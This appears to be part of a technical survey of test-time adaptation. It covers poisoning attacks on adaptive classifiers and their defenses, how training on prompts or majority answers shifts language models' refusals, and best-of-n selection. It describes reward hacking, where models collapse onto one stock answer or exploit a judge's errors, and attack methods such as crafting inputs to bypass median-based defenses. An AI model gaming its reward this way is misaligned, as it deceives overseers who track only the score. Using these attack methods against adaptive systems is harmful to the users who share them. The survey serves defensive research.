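| Hoang and colleagues | Labels for own images and the model's predictions | Unmodified images that the model got wrong | PeTTA's error rises from 34% to 47% on CIFAR-10-C |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Original weights | Altered images in the same batch as triggered ones | About 90% success with near-normal class proportions |

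### Medians in place of means

The most direct defense against distorted statistics is to use ones that are harder to distort. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the batch mean with the median. In the earlier batch, with 19 activations at 0 and one at 100, the mean is 5 but the median is 0, so the other users' activations don't shift. A single malicious value can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, but moving the median that far requires malicious values to make up at least half of the batch.

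In tests on ImageNet-C where 10% of each batch was malicious, MedBN cut the success rate of targeted attacks on statistics replacement from 97.78% to 0.36%. When there was no attack, it raised the error rate from 66.62% to 69.55%.

The theorem limits how far malicious values can move the median, but they can still move it a long way. Suppose 40% of the values in a batch are malicious and very high. The honest values then fill the bottom 60% of the batch, so the batch median falls at their 83rd percentile. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack success rate against MedBN rose from 7% when malicious images made up 5% of the batch to 38% when they made up 40%.

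MedBN also leaves the variance open to attack, because it still averages the squared distances from the median. In the batch of 20, that average is 100²/20 = 500, which gives a standard deviation of about 22. Normalization then shrinks a difference of 1 between two honest images to less than 0.05. Park and colleagues found that using a median for the spread as well gave strong protection, but they did not adopt it because accuracy dropped too much.

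Later attacks exposed a bigger problem with MedBN. Attackers usually find effective malicious images by following gradients, but the gradient of a median is zero for every value except the middle one, so searching through MedBN itself gives them little guidance. Rifat and colleagues instead crafted the images against ordinary batch normalization and then submitted them to a model that used MedBN, which did little to stop the damage. Nguyen and Nguyen did the same and succeeded about 80% of the time. The very low success rates of attacks against MedBN thus partly reflect how hard it makes the search, a difficulty attackers can avoid by searching against ordinary batch normalization.

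### Filters, averages and altered copies

Skipping uncertain inputs, as EATA and SAR do, defends better against some poisoned inputs than others. When Su and colleagues added a strict entropy threshold, the error rate under their high-entropy attack fell from 73.86% to 35.86%. The error rate under an attack using images crafted to get confident wrong predictions fell only from 54.07% to 46.24%.

Other attacks also tend to produce confident predictions. Park and colleagues found that filtering reduced the share of malicious images from 20% to no less than 15%. The malicious images also had small gradients, so SAR's protection against large gradients didn't help much. An entropy filter also needs the model's predictions before it can reject an image, so in a network that uses batch statistics, a rejected image has already affected the batch mean.

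Blending the batch statistics with the stored ones limits an attacker's influence but also limits adaptation. In tests by Rifat and colleagues, giving the stored statistics a weight of 80% lowered the error under attack from 38.87% to 34.22%, still far above the 19.98% without an attack. The best weight also varied between adaptation methods.

Slow weight averages and training on altered copies of the test images look like stronger defenses. When Su and colleagues combined them with an entropy threshold, the error rate was about 20% under both of their attacks, close to Tent's error with no attack. A slow average dilutes each malicious update, and alterations such as flips and color changes disrupt the precise patterns that an attacker adds to an image.

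Both defenses have since proved less reliable. CoTTA's slow average cut the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%. Blurring, cropping and flipping the malicious images brought it back to about 41%, even without optimizing the attack against the average. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) combines predictions over altered copies, which protects against images crafted on a separate model, but the defense collapsed when the attacker accounted for the random alterations.

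Training on altered copies can also create a weakness. In a two-class simulation, Hoang and colleagues found that resubmitted mistakes caused collapse only if the model also trained on altered copies. Each altered copy of a misclassified image keeps the wrong label, so the model learns to misclassify similar images too. In Su's tests, the attacker relied on small added patterns that alterations destroy, but a resubmitted photograph has no such pattern. Adding altered copies to stop crafted images may therefore make the model more vulnerable to ordinary ones.

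Slower updates and anchors to the original model reduced the damage from resubmission but didn't eliminate it.

### Isolation per user or session

Attacks that work through batch statistics mostly don't carry over to language models, which normalize each token separately. Some of the most striking results therefore don't apply to language models, including those of Wu and colleagues, who usually ignored changes to the weights. The trigger attack is also weaker evidence about models other than image classifiers, since Nguyen and Nguyen tested it on methods that adapt batch normalization layers.

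Attacks within a batch also depend on the attacker's images arriving close together. If an attacker supplies 1% of a service's traffic and the service fills batches of 200 at random, only about one batch in 25,000 contains ten or more of the attacker's images, the 5% that Wu's attack used. Random batching therefore gives a large service some protection, although an attacker who can time submissions would do much better.

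Cong's attack on test-time training needed no shared batch, because the model adapted to each image in turn and kept the updated weights. Any system in which many users' inputs update the same weights, adapter or memory is vulnerable in the same way, including a language model with harmful prompts in its test stream.

Isolation closes this route by giving each user a separate copy of whatever adapts:

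θᵤ* = Adapt(θ; inputs from user u)

If the service adapts the model separately for each user, one user's inputs can't affect another user's results. The service must also compute any batch statistics separately for each user. This isolation removes an attacker's influence over other users, however the malicious inputs are designed, whereas a median or a slow average only reduces it.

Storing a copy for each user can take little space, because methods such as Tent change so few parameters that an operator could keep one shared network and a small set of changes per user. The larger drawback is that each copy adapts to fewer inputs and has to learn every useful correction separately.

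Isolation leaves several problems unsolved:

- **Users can attack their own copy.** Someone who submits photographs gains little by making the classifier mislabel them. A user who wants harmful instructions from an assistant gains exactly what they want by eroding its refusals.
- **One user's inputs may contain another person's material.** A camera can record an object with a trigger on it, and a user can paste in a document that someone else wrote. Separating accounts doesn't separate these sources.
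- **Mistakes can still build up within a copy.** A user who keeps retrying a failed input could reinforce the error without any attacker. Starting afresh with each session limits how long this lasts, while a permanent copy for each user doesn't.

Isolating copies of a model also fails as a defense if the copies later share what they have learned. In federated systems, separate devices adapt to their own data and then exchange updates. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning attacks to this setting, where a malicious participant can affect the others through these updates. The same risk arises when an operator adapts a model separately for each user and then merges the results into the next shared version.

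## Language models that train on their own prompts and majority answers

Adaptation can also change a language model's refusals when nobody is attacking it. Two methods need no data beyond the prompts and the model's own answers. One trains the model on each prompt before it answers. The other, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains the model to give the answer it already gives most often. Researchers developed both to improve reasoning, and neither uses information about whether a request is harmful.

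### Training on the prompt before answering

Language models learn from text by predicting each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Prompt training continues this process during use. For a prompt with tokens x₁ to xₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The system handles each request in three steps:

1. Compute the loss on the user's prompt and take a few gradient steps to lower it, changing either all the weights or a small adapter.
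2. Write the response with the changed weights.
3. Restore the original weights.

The adaptation is episodic, and the loss covers only the user's words. Lowering this loss makes the prompt more predictable to the model but gives it no example of a good response. The gradient condition implies that such a step could strengthen or weaken refusals.

In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) measured the effect on seven open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They drew ten responses from each model to each of 50 harmful requests. When the models updated an adapter, the average share of requests that got at least one harmful response rose from 4% to 17%.

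That 17% takes the most harmful number of steps for each model. The full results give lower averages for any fixed number of steps:

| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 6% | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 16% | 4% | 14% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 0% | 22% | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
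| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 8% |
| Average | 4% | 13% | 10% | 7% | 6% |

With 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points, so Llama 3 70B's rise from 4% to 8% is a difference of two requests. Picking the highest of four noisy results also exaggerates any increase. Still, the effect on some of the smaller models is too large to dismiss. Qwen2.5 7B went from one request to 19 after a single step. On a second benchmark with 100 requests, again taking the highest result gives a rise from 5% to 23%.

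The two largest models hardly changed on either benchmark, but Antonelli and colleagues adapted the settings for training them from smaller models instead of tuning them separately. In one exception, Qwen3 32B went from 5 harmful results to 12 on a third set of 48 requests about weapons and illegal drugs.

Refusals of harmless requests also changed, though not always in the same direction. Llama 3 8B refused 30% of these requests before training and 10% after two steps, so it became more compliant in general. Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2% to 7% after the single step that most weakened its refusals of harmful ones, so it got worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

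Antonelli and colleagues also ran prompt training through Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning models. Neither Qwen3 8B nor GPT-OSS 120B gave a harmful response to any of the 50 requests after five or ten steps. This is only weak evidence that the service is safer, because the local copy of Qwen3 8B gave just one harmful response at those step counts. Shorter runs through the service also had no effect, although one step locally had produced harmful responses to 16% of requests. The researchers reused their local settings, so other settings might have had an effect.

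When an attacker chose the training data, the models gave harmful responses to over 90% of requests on average, and the commercial service didn't prevent this.

The study did not test whether prompt training improved reasoning, so there is no measured benefit to weigh against the harm. The reasoning gains it cites from earlier work, such as better results on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, come from related methods that train on worked examples. An operator would need evidence that training on the prompt alone helps before accepting even a small drop in refusals.

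### Rewarding the majority answer

TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets its training signal from agreement among a model's own answers. Each update has four steps:

1. Sample many responses to the same prompt.
2. Extract the final answer from each response and find the most common one.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Change the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely, then continue to the next prompts with the new weights.

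Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times, and five responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. Responses that match the majority answer, 12, get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 0.625. GRPO, a common training algorithm, subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.48 here. Responses ending in 12 get a score of +0.77 and the other three get −1.29. The update makes 12 more likely, whether or not it is correct.

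The method works because the majority answer is often more accurate than a single response. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the correct answer wins the vote, and training can push its share toward 100%. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, training pushes the correct answer's share toward 0%. Entropy minimization on a single request has the same weakness.

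On reasoning tests, the gains can be large. The following results come from Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, who tested Qwen2.5-7B, and from Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, who tested the two smaller models:

| Model | Test | Before | After TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 (competition math) | 7.5% | 22.1% |
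| Qwen2.5-7B | AMC (easier competition math) | 33.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 (mixed math) | 59.1% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 36.8% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPQA (advanced science) | 26.8% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GPQA | 27.8% | 26.1% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the first gain is from about two correct answers to about seven. Yang and colleagues also trained the same model on the correct answers to the test problems. That model scored 62.7% on AIME 2024 and 90.8% on MATH-500, which are rough upper limits. Majority reward therefore produced about a quarter of the possible gain on the harder test and two thirds on the easier one, as one would expect if the majority is wrong more often on hard problems.

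In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same procedure on large sets of practice problems and then tested the model on different ones. At its best, Qwen2.5-Math-7B roughly doubled its accuracy. On two of the three practice sets, it did about as well as a copy trained on correct answers.

When they also applied the method directly to the test problems, as TTRL does, the trained model's majority answers were only modestly better than the untrained model's. Much of the benefit of TTRL may therefore be that the model learns to give in one try an answer it could already have reached by voting. An operator who can sample many responses could get that benefit without changing any weights.

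The gains also depend on the model's earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority reward gave lasting improvements only in models that had already received extra training on mathematics. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model benefited only after the researchers fine-tuned it on detailed worked reasoning. Rewarding the model's confidence instead of its majority answer led to collapse in every setting.

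### Refusals under majority reward

An assistant that uses TTRL would apply it to whatever prompts arrive, including harmful ones. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested how TTRL affects refusals in five small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models on AMC math problems alone, or mixed with either harmful prompts or ordinary instructions from a public dataset. The mixes had about three added prompts for every five math problems, and the training had no penalty for moving away from the original model.

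They then measured harmful compliance on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. These are the results on JailbreakV-28k, one of three sets:

| Model | Before | Math only | Math and harmful prompts | Math and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
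| Llama 3B | 4–5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

Training on math alone made little difference to harmful compliance. Across the five models and three sets of jailbreak prompts, 14 of the 15 rates moved by six points or less. The exception was Llama 3B, whose rate on one set fell from 35% to 5%. That change was an improvement, but it was large and unexplained, so an operator can't assume that training on a stream of math problems won't change how often a model refuses.

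Adding harmful prompts mostly made the models safer. Harmful compliance fell in 13 of the 15 cases, was unchanged in one and rose in one. This is an accidental result of the software counting the last token of each response as its "answer" in the vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, so their votes are concentrated on a few answers, while harmful responses end in many different ways, so their votes are spread across many.

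For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful prompt in three of ten responses, all with the same ending, and complies in the other seven, each with a different ending. Refusal wins the vote with three matching endings against one for each harmful response. More generally, if refusals share one ending and harmful responses divide evenly among k endings, refusals win when their share exceeds

1 / (k + 1)

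If compliant answers are split evenly among seven different endings, refusal becomes the most common answer once its share exceeds 12.5%. A model that complied 85% of the time could therefore still learn to refuse.

Khattar and colleagues describe the overall pattern as amplification, meaning that TTRL strengthens whatever a model already tends to do. The vote-counting rule explains the results better, because it can favor refusals even when they are in the minority. Amplification does fit the result for Qwen 1.5B, which went from 82% to 94% harmful compliance on the set of jailbreak prompts that worked best against it. But on the same set, Qwen 0.5B fell from 74% to 0%, and Llama 8B fell from 90% to 88%. Both models mostly complied before training, so amplification should have increased their compliance.

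This makes the safety gain fragile. If the software instead sorted whole responses into "refuse" and "comply", the more common behavior would win the vote. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused fewer than half of harmful prompts in the least-represented languages, so the vote would often strengthen the failure the operator wanted to fix. Khattar and colleagues did not report how often the trained models refused harmless requests, so some of the apparent safety could come from models that had become less useful in general.

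Training on ordinary instructions instead raised harmful compliance in all five models, from 4% to 20% in Llama 3B. Amplification doesn't explain this either, since the models mostly refused jailbreak prompts beforehand. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for following instructions makes them more willing to follow harmful ones. That is plausible, but they didn't isolate the cause, and a vote on the last token is a poor test of whether a response follows an instruction.

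This is probably their most important result for a deployed assistant, because it receives mostly ordinary instructions. The earlier example with a batch of legitimate requests pointed to the same danger.

Adding harmful prompts or ordinary instructions also reduced the reasoning gains. On AMC, Llama 3B improved from 22.0% to 31.5% with math alone. It ended between 18.1% and 21.7% with harmful prompts added and at 16.9% with ordinary instructions added, all below its starting score. Llama 8B reached 14.0% with math alone but 0% with one set of harmful prompts. The Qwen models lost less and stayed above their starting scores. Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed streams for 350 steps instead of 250, so a shortage of math training doesn't explain the losses.

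A filter can withhold rewards when the majority answer isn't a number. When the stream included harmful prompts, this filter prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of reasoning in Qwen 0.5B. Khattar and colleagues also crafted prompts that got past it and made some models more compliant. Even without such prompts, the filter works only because math answers are easy to recognize. It would block all learning from requests whose proper answer is a paragraph or a refusal.

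### Collapse onto one answer

A model can earn full majority reward by giving the same answer to every prompt, whether or not that answer is correct, because all its sampled answers then match the majority. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* with a hypothetical model that answers 0 to every math problem.

Shafayat and colleagues observed a real case when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 difficult problems. Its accuracy on other problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. By step 1,200, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by a boxed 1. Khattar and colleagues saw a milder version in Llama 1B, which often called a question "a classic problem" and answered 0.

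This is reward hacking, which means raising a score through behavior the score was not meant to reward. It is hard to notice from the reward alone, because an operator who watched only agreement among the answers would see steady success. In Shafayat's experiment, agreement jumped as accuracy collapsed. Yang and colleagues found that agreement rose much faster under majority reward than under training on correct answers, and that accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its maximum.

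Collapse is less likely on a small, fixed set of prompts. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model soon settled on one answer to each problem, but accuracy stayed high. They suggest learning then stops because every response to a problem gets the same reward. In the eight-response example, if all eight responses ended in 12, each reward would equal the average, so every score would be zero.

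A large stream of prompts keeps including some on which the model's answers disagree, and the model can remove that disagreement by giving the same stock answer to all of them. An assistant's traffic is a large stream of this kind. For refusals, the equivalent shortcut would be to refuse everything or comply with everything, and majority reward would score both equally.

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to prevent collapse:

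- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so correct answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to choose a stopping point. Nobody has shown that refusals would peak at the same step as math accuracy.
- **Fixing the majority answers in advance.** The original model voted once on every problem, and training used those answers throughout. This was stable and gave similar gains. Like an anchor, it also preserves the original model's mistakes.
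- **Using easier problems.** Training on the easiest third of the problems avoided collapse for three full passes through the data. The researchers could select these problems without labels by choosing those with the strongest majorities. A harmful request that the model consistently answers would pass the same test.

### What exploration can and cannot prevent

Another common remedy is exploration, a training term that keeps a model's answers varied. Researchers had mostly chosen its strength by trial and error. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, used a simplified model of a single question to work out how strong it has to be.

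In one version, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the n possible answers toward equal probabilities with strength c. If one answer leads with probability M and the others are equally likely, the two forces balance when

c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

With ten possible answers, the model commits to whichever answer led at the start if c is below 0.10, and all the answers end up equally likely if c is above 0.28. Between those values, the result depends on how likely the leading answer is at the start. At c = 0.2, for example, the equation has solutions at M = 0.24 and M = 0.76. A leading answer that starts above 24% grows until it reaches 76%, while one that starts below 24% loses its lead.

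In this model, exploration of this kind can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it treats every answer alike, so it never changes which answer is ahead. Hwang and Hwang conclude that correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes between answers, such as a verifier.

Variety can also keep a model from refusing reliably. With only two responses, "refuse" and "comply", the balance is c = 2M(1 − M), so at c = 0.18 the more common response settles at 90%. If the model initially refuses a harmful request 60% of the time, it would end up refusing 90% of the time, and exploration would prevent it from ever refusing reliably. If it initially complies 60% of the time, it would end up complying 90% of the time, with exploration preserving a few refusals.

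Hwang and Hwang also analyzed a bonus for rare answers, which is closer to what researchers use in practice. An answer that appears N times in a group of G responses gets a bonus of −c log(N/G). Near collapse, a typical group of eight has seven identical answers and one different one. The rewards are:

- **Majority answer:** 1 + c log(8/7)
- **Other answer:** c log 8

The other answer gets the higher reward if c log 7 is greater than 1, so c has to be above 0.51. This threshold applies if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the bonus is added after the division, it has to be about two to three times as large, because the division magnifies only the majority reward.

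They tested this prediction on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. A problem counted as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the model's answers. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems that were undecided at the start collapsed within 200 steps. Applying a bonus of 0.6 before the division cut this to between 0% and 2%, while applying the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

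With the bonus that prevented collapse, at least one of 32 responses was correct on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But average accuracy per response was 36.5% with the bonus, which was below the 48.1% without it and only slightly above the 35.4% before any training.

The extra correct answers are useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 responses, accuracy was 52.6% after ordinary majority training, 56.9% after training with the bonus, and 60.3% with the untrained model.

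## Correcting each response with an outside judge or a few labels

Correcting a wrong majority requires evidence from outside the model, such as scores from a judge (for example, a moderation classifier or a reward model) or a few human-labeled examples. Some systems use this evidence to retrain the assistant, for instance on attacks that a judge has detected or on rewards from live users. A more cautious approach keeps the assistant's weights fixed and changes only its input, the choice among its responses, or the judge. These corrections usually last for only one response, which avoids most of the dangers of a long test stream, but they depend heavily on the judge.

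### Adjusting a prompt until the answer scores as harmless

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, with 4,096 numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) keep the user's words the same and search for changes to these numbers that make the model's answer less harmful.

The judge is OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, such as violence and instructions for self-harm. The method uses the highest of the 13 scores, so an answer counts as safe only if it scores low in every category. Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the score of the answer they produce. The classifier provides no gradient, so the method estimates one by trial and error:

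1. Generate an answer from the current embeddings and score it. Stop if the score is below 0.1.
2. Otherwise, add random noise Uᵢ to the embeddings, scaled by a small number μ. Do this eight times, and generate and score an answer each time.
3. Estimate the gradient as g = (1/8) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ.
4. Rescale g to length 1 and move the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
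5. If the cosine similarity between the new and original embeddings is below 0.2, pull the new ones back to that limit. Return to step 1, for up to ten rounds.

In a simplified case with two numbers, two trials and μ = 0.1, the current answer scores 0.6. Noise in the direction (1, 0) lowers the score to 0.5, and noise in the direction (0, 1) raises it to 0.8. The estimate is the average of −1 × (1, 0) and 2 × (0, 1), which is (−0.5, 1). The step therefore increases the first number and decreases the second, and both changes should lower the score.

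The limit in step 5 is loose, since a cosine of 0.2 lets an embedding rotate by up to 78 degrees. Even so, the token closest to each adjusted embedding was always the original token.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested the method on 2,000 harmful requests disguised as jailbreaks and 400 direct harmful requests. The table shows how many prompts led to answers that the classifier flagged:

| Model | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after | Direct requests, before | Direct requests, after |
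|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5 4B | 126 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 42 | 14 |

They also ran three other defenses on Llama 3.1 8B. SmoothLLM, which scrambles characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote, left 122 of the jailbreaks flagged. AdaSteer, which shifts the model's activations in directions linked to refusal and harm, left 85. RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a vote, left 199. On direct requests, AdaSteer and RESTA did worse than no defense. But none of the three searches for a low moderation score, which is what the test measured.

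### What the zero leaves open

The search continues until the classifier's score falls below 0.1, and the evaluation then uses the same classifier to count flagged answers. A count of zero therefore shows only that every search reached its stopping point. A human reader, or even a second classifier, might still judge some of the answers harmful.

The score also differs from harmful compliance. Saglam and Kalogerias point out that a refusal can score high if it repeats the harmful request. Useful, harmless answers score low, but so would evasive or nonsensical ones.

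They cut every answer off at 128 tokens, or about a hundred words, reasoning that any harmful passage within that window is enough to raise the score. This misses harm that comes later, such as instructions that could follow a hundred words of warnings and background.

The check on benign requests has a similar gap, because the researchers didn't measure whether the answers were still useful. Harm scores didn't rise for any model on the 210 harmless prompts, which resemble jailbreaks. The method keeps the first answer if it scores below 0.1, so most legitimate requests should get their original answer. The uncertain cases are legitimate requests whose first answers score higher, such as a request for a violent scene in a novel.

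An operator with access to this classifier could instead block flagged answers. That would bring every "after" column to zero, including Gemma's, without a search that averages 12 seconds per prompt on Llama. The search is worthwhile only if its answers are better than a standard refusal message, which the study didn't test.

It is also unclear how much the estimated gradient contributes. The jailbreak prompts averaged 142 tokens, so Llama's embeddings for a typical prompt contain about 580,000 numbers. With eight random trials, the estimate would be almost at right angles to the true gradient (a cosine similarity of about 0.004), even for a perfectly smooth score. Llama's results hardly depended on the number of trials, and a single one could be enough. Perhaps almost any small disturbance makes Llama more likely to refuse a jailbreak. Two simple controls would help settle this: taking a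 step of the same length in a random direction, and releasing the lowest-scoring of the nine answers that each round already generates.

Gemma's results suggest a limit that matters more for deployment shift. Saglam and Kalogerias conclude that the method amplifies a model's existing safety training and can't fully replace it. The method might therefore still help in poorly represented languages, where Aziz and colleagues found that models often still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But the judge would also have to recognize harm in those languages.

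### Choosing among several answers

Best-of-n selection is simpler. The operator samples n responses and releases the one that a judge, often a reward model, scores highest. Because selection needs only the finished responses, it also works for customers who use a model through its provider's interface.

Suppose an assistant refuses a harmful request only 20% of the time, and the judge always ranks refusals first. The judge's top choice from n responses will then be a refusal with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 83% for eight responses and 97% for sixteen. Majority reward would probably have made the same assistant comply every time. But selection can't help if the assistant never refuses.

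Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, add revision to selection:

1. The model writes five responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. The model reads the best and the worst response and writes a critique of why one is better.
3. It turns the critique into suggestions, then writes five new responses that follow them.
4. The reward model scores the new responses, and the best and worst so far go into the next round.
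5. After two rounds, the system releases the highest-scoring of all 15 responses.

This method raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model from 44.1% to 69.7% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The Llama model had learned to follow instructions but had no training on preferences. Meta's own preference-trained version of Llama scored 59.0%. In a smaller comparison with GPT-4 as the judge, the 15 revised responses beat the best of 60 unrevised ones 57.5% of the time.

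The evidence on safety is weaker. For two of the benchmarks, including the harmful questions of BeaverTails, the reported score comes from the same reward model that the method optimizes against. XSTest is a more independent check because it uses a different classifier to label responses as refusing or complying. Accuracy there rose from 87.8% to 90.4% for the model without preference training, and from 88.7% to 89.6% for Meta's version.

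Some of the improvement in quality may also come from longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, the first model's win rate rose from 16.8% to 40.5%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 27.8% to 33.0%.

Li and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 9.3 quadrillion calculations per request, while training the same model on preferences takes about 73,000 quadrillion. The method therefore saves compute when used occasionally, but after roughly 7,800 requests it will have used more than training would. It also requires a capable model. When they applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, the reward scores fell with each round, which they attribute to the model's weaker ability to follow the critiques.

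### How selection exploits a judge's mistakes

A larger n gives the operator more chances to find a good response, but also more chances to find one that the judge overrates. To see the effect, suppose the assistant still refuses 20% of the time, and that 1% of its responses are harmful ones that the judge mistakenly scores above any refusal. Selection then releases a refusal only if the batch contains at least one refusal and no overrated response, which has probability

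0.99ⁿ − 0.79ⁿ

| Number of responses (n) | Chance of releasing a refusal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 512 | 0.6% |

A judge with a 1% error rate almost always selects a harmful response when choosing from n = 512 responses, even though it would do very well in an ordinary test. This is over-optimization, a form of reward hacking in which the score the judge gives keeps rising after the true quality has started to fall.

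*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, under fairly general conditions, true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The judge's scores go up in all four cases, so they can't be used to tell which is happening.

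Deployment shift makes the problem worse. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a reward model to choose among up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512 responses. On BIG-Bench Hard, which covers varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Yu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to problems much harder than those the reward model was trained on. On these problems, the reward model favored responses with the surface features of good reasoning, such as long step-by-step explanations, whether or not the answer was right.

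Their remedy, called caution, lowers the score of unfamiliar responses. A small network P learns to predict the reward model's internal features T on typical responses. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual ones, so its error can serve as a penalty:

adjusted score = reward − λ ‖P − T‖²

They trained P only on responses to GSM8K problems and then applied it to all three tests:

| What selects the response | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
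|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On the two less familiar tests, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, caution demoted a wrong answer that also lacked the required format and promoted a short, correctly formatted one.

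They expect the method to carry over to safety, but favoring familiar responses is risky there. If an assistant usually complies with harmful requests in Swahili, a refusal is the unusual response. A penalty trained on those Swahili responses would favor compliance, just as an anchor preserves the original model's mistakes. Training the penalty on English requests that the assistant correctly refuses would make more sense, provided that the reward model treats refusals in the two languages similarly.

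Another remedy is to select less aggressively. In soft best-of-n, the system picks each response with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). If two responses score 3 and 2, the system picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when λ = 1, and nearly always when λ is very large. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with an artificial judge that was accurate except on its top 5% of responses, where a higher score meant lower quality. With a well-chosen λ, true quality was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

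The algorithm needs examples with both the judge's score and the true quality to choose λ or n. An operator can collect these once before deployment, but the best setting may change when the inputs do. If the judge is wrong throughout, it is best not to select at all.

It is still unclear how far to trust a judge. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 result in which selecting from more than 16 responses did harm when a quarter of the judge's training labels were wrong. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a variant of best-of-N that eliminates over-optimization in theory but may be too conservative in practice. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues that the right amount of trust also depends on how the scores are distributed across the candidate responses. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*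 (2026) calibrates the weights of an ensemble to reduce over-optimization and tests this on math and questions about images.

### Selecting by a written preference

An operator can also do without a learned judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, score each response using the probabilities that the assistant itself assigns to it, once with a written preference in the prompt and once without:

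score = (1 − λ) log p(response | request) + λ log p(response | request and preference)

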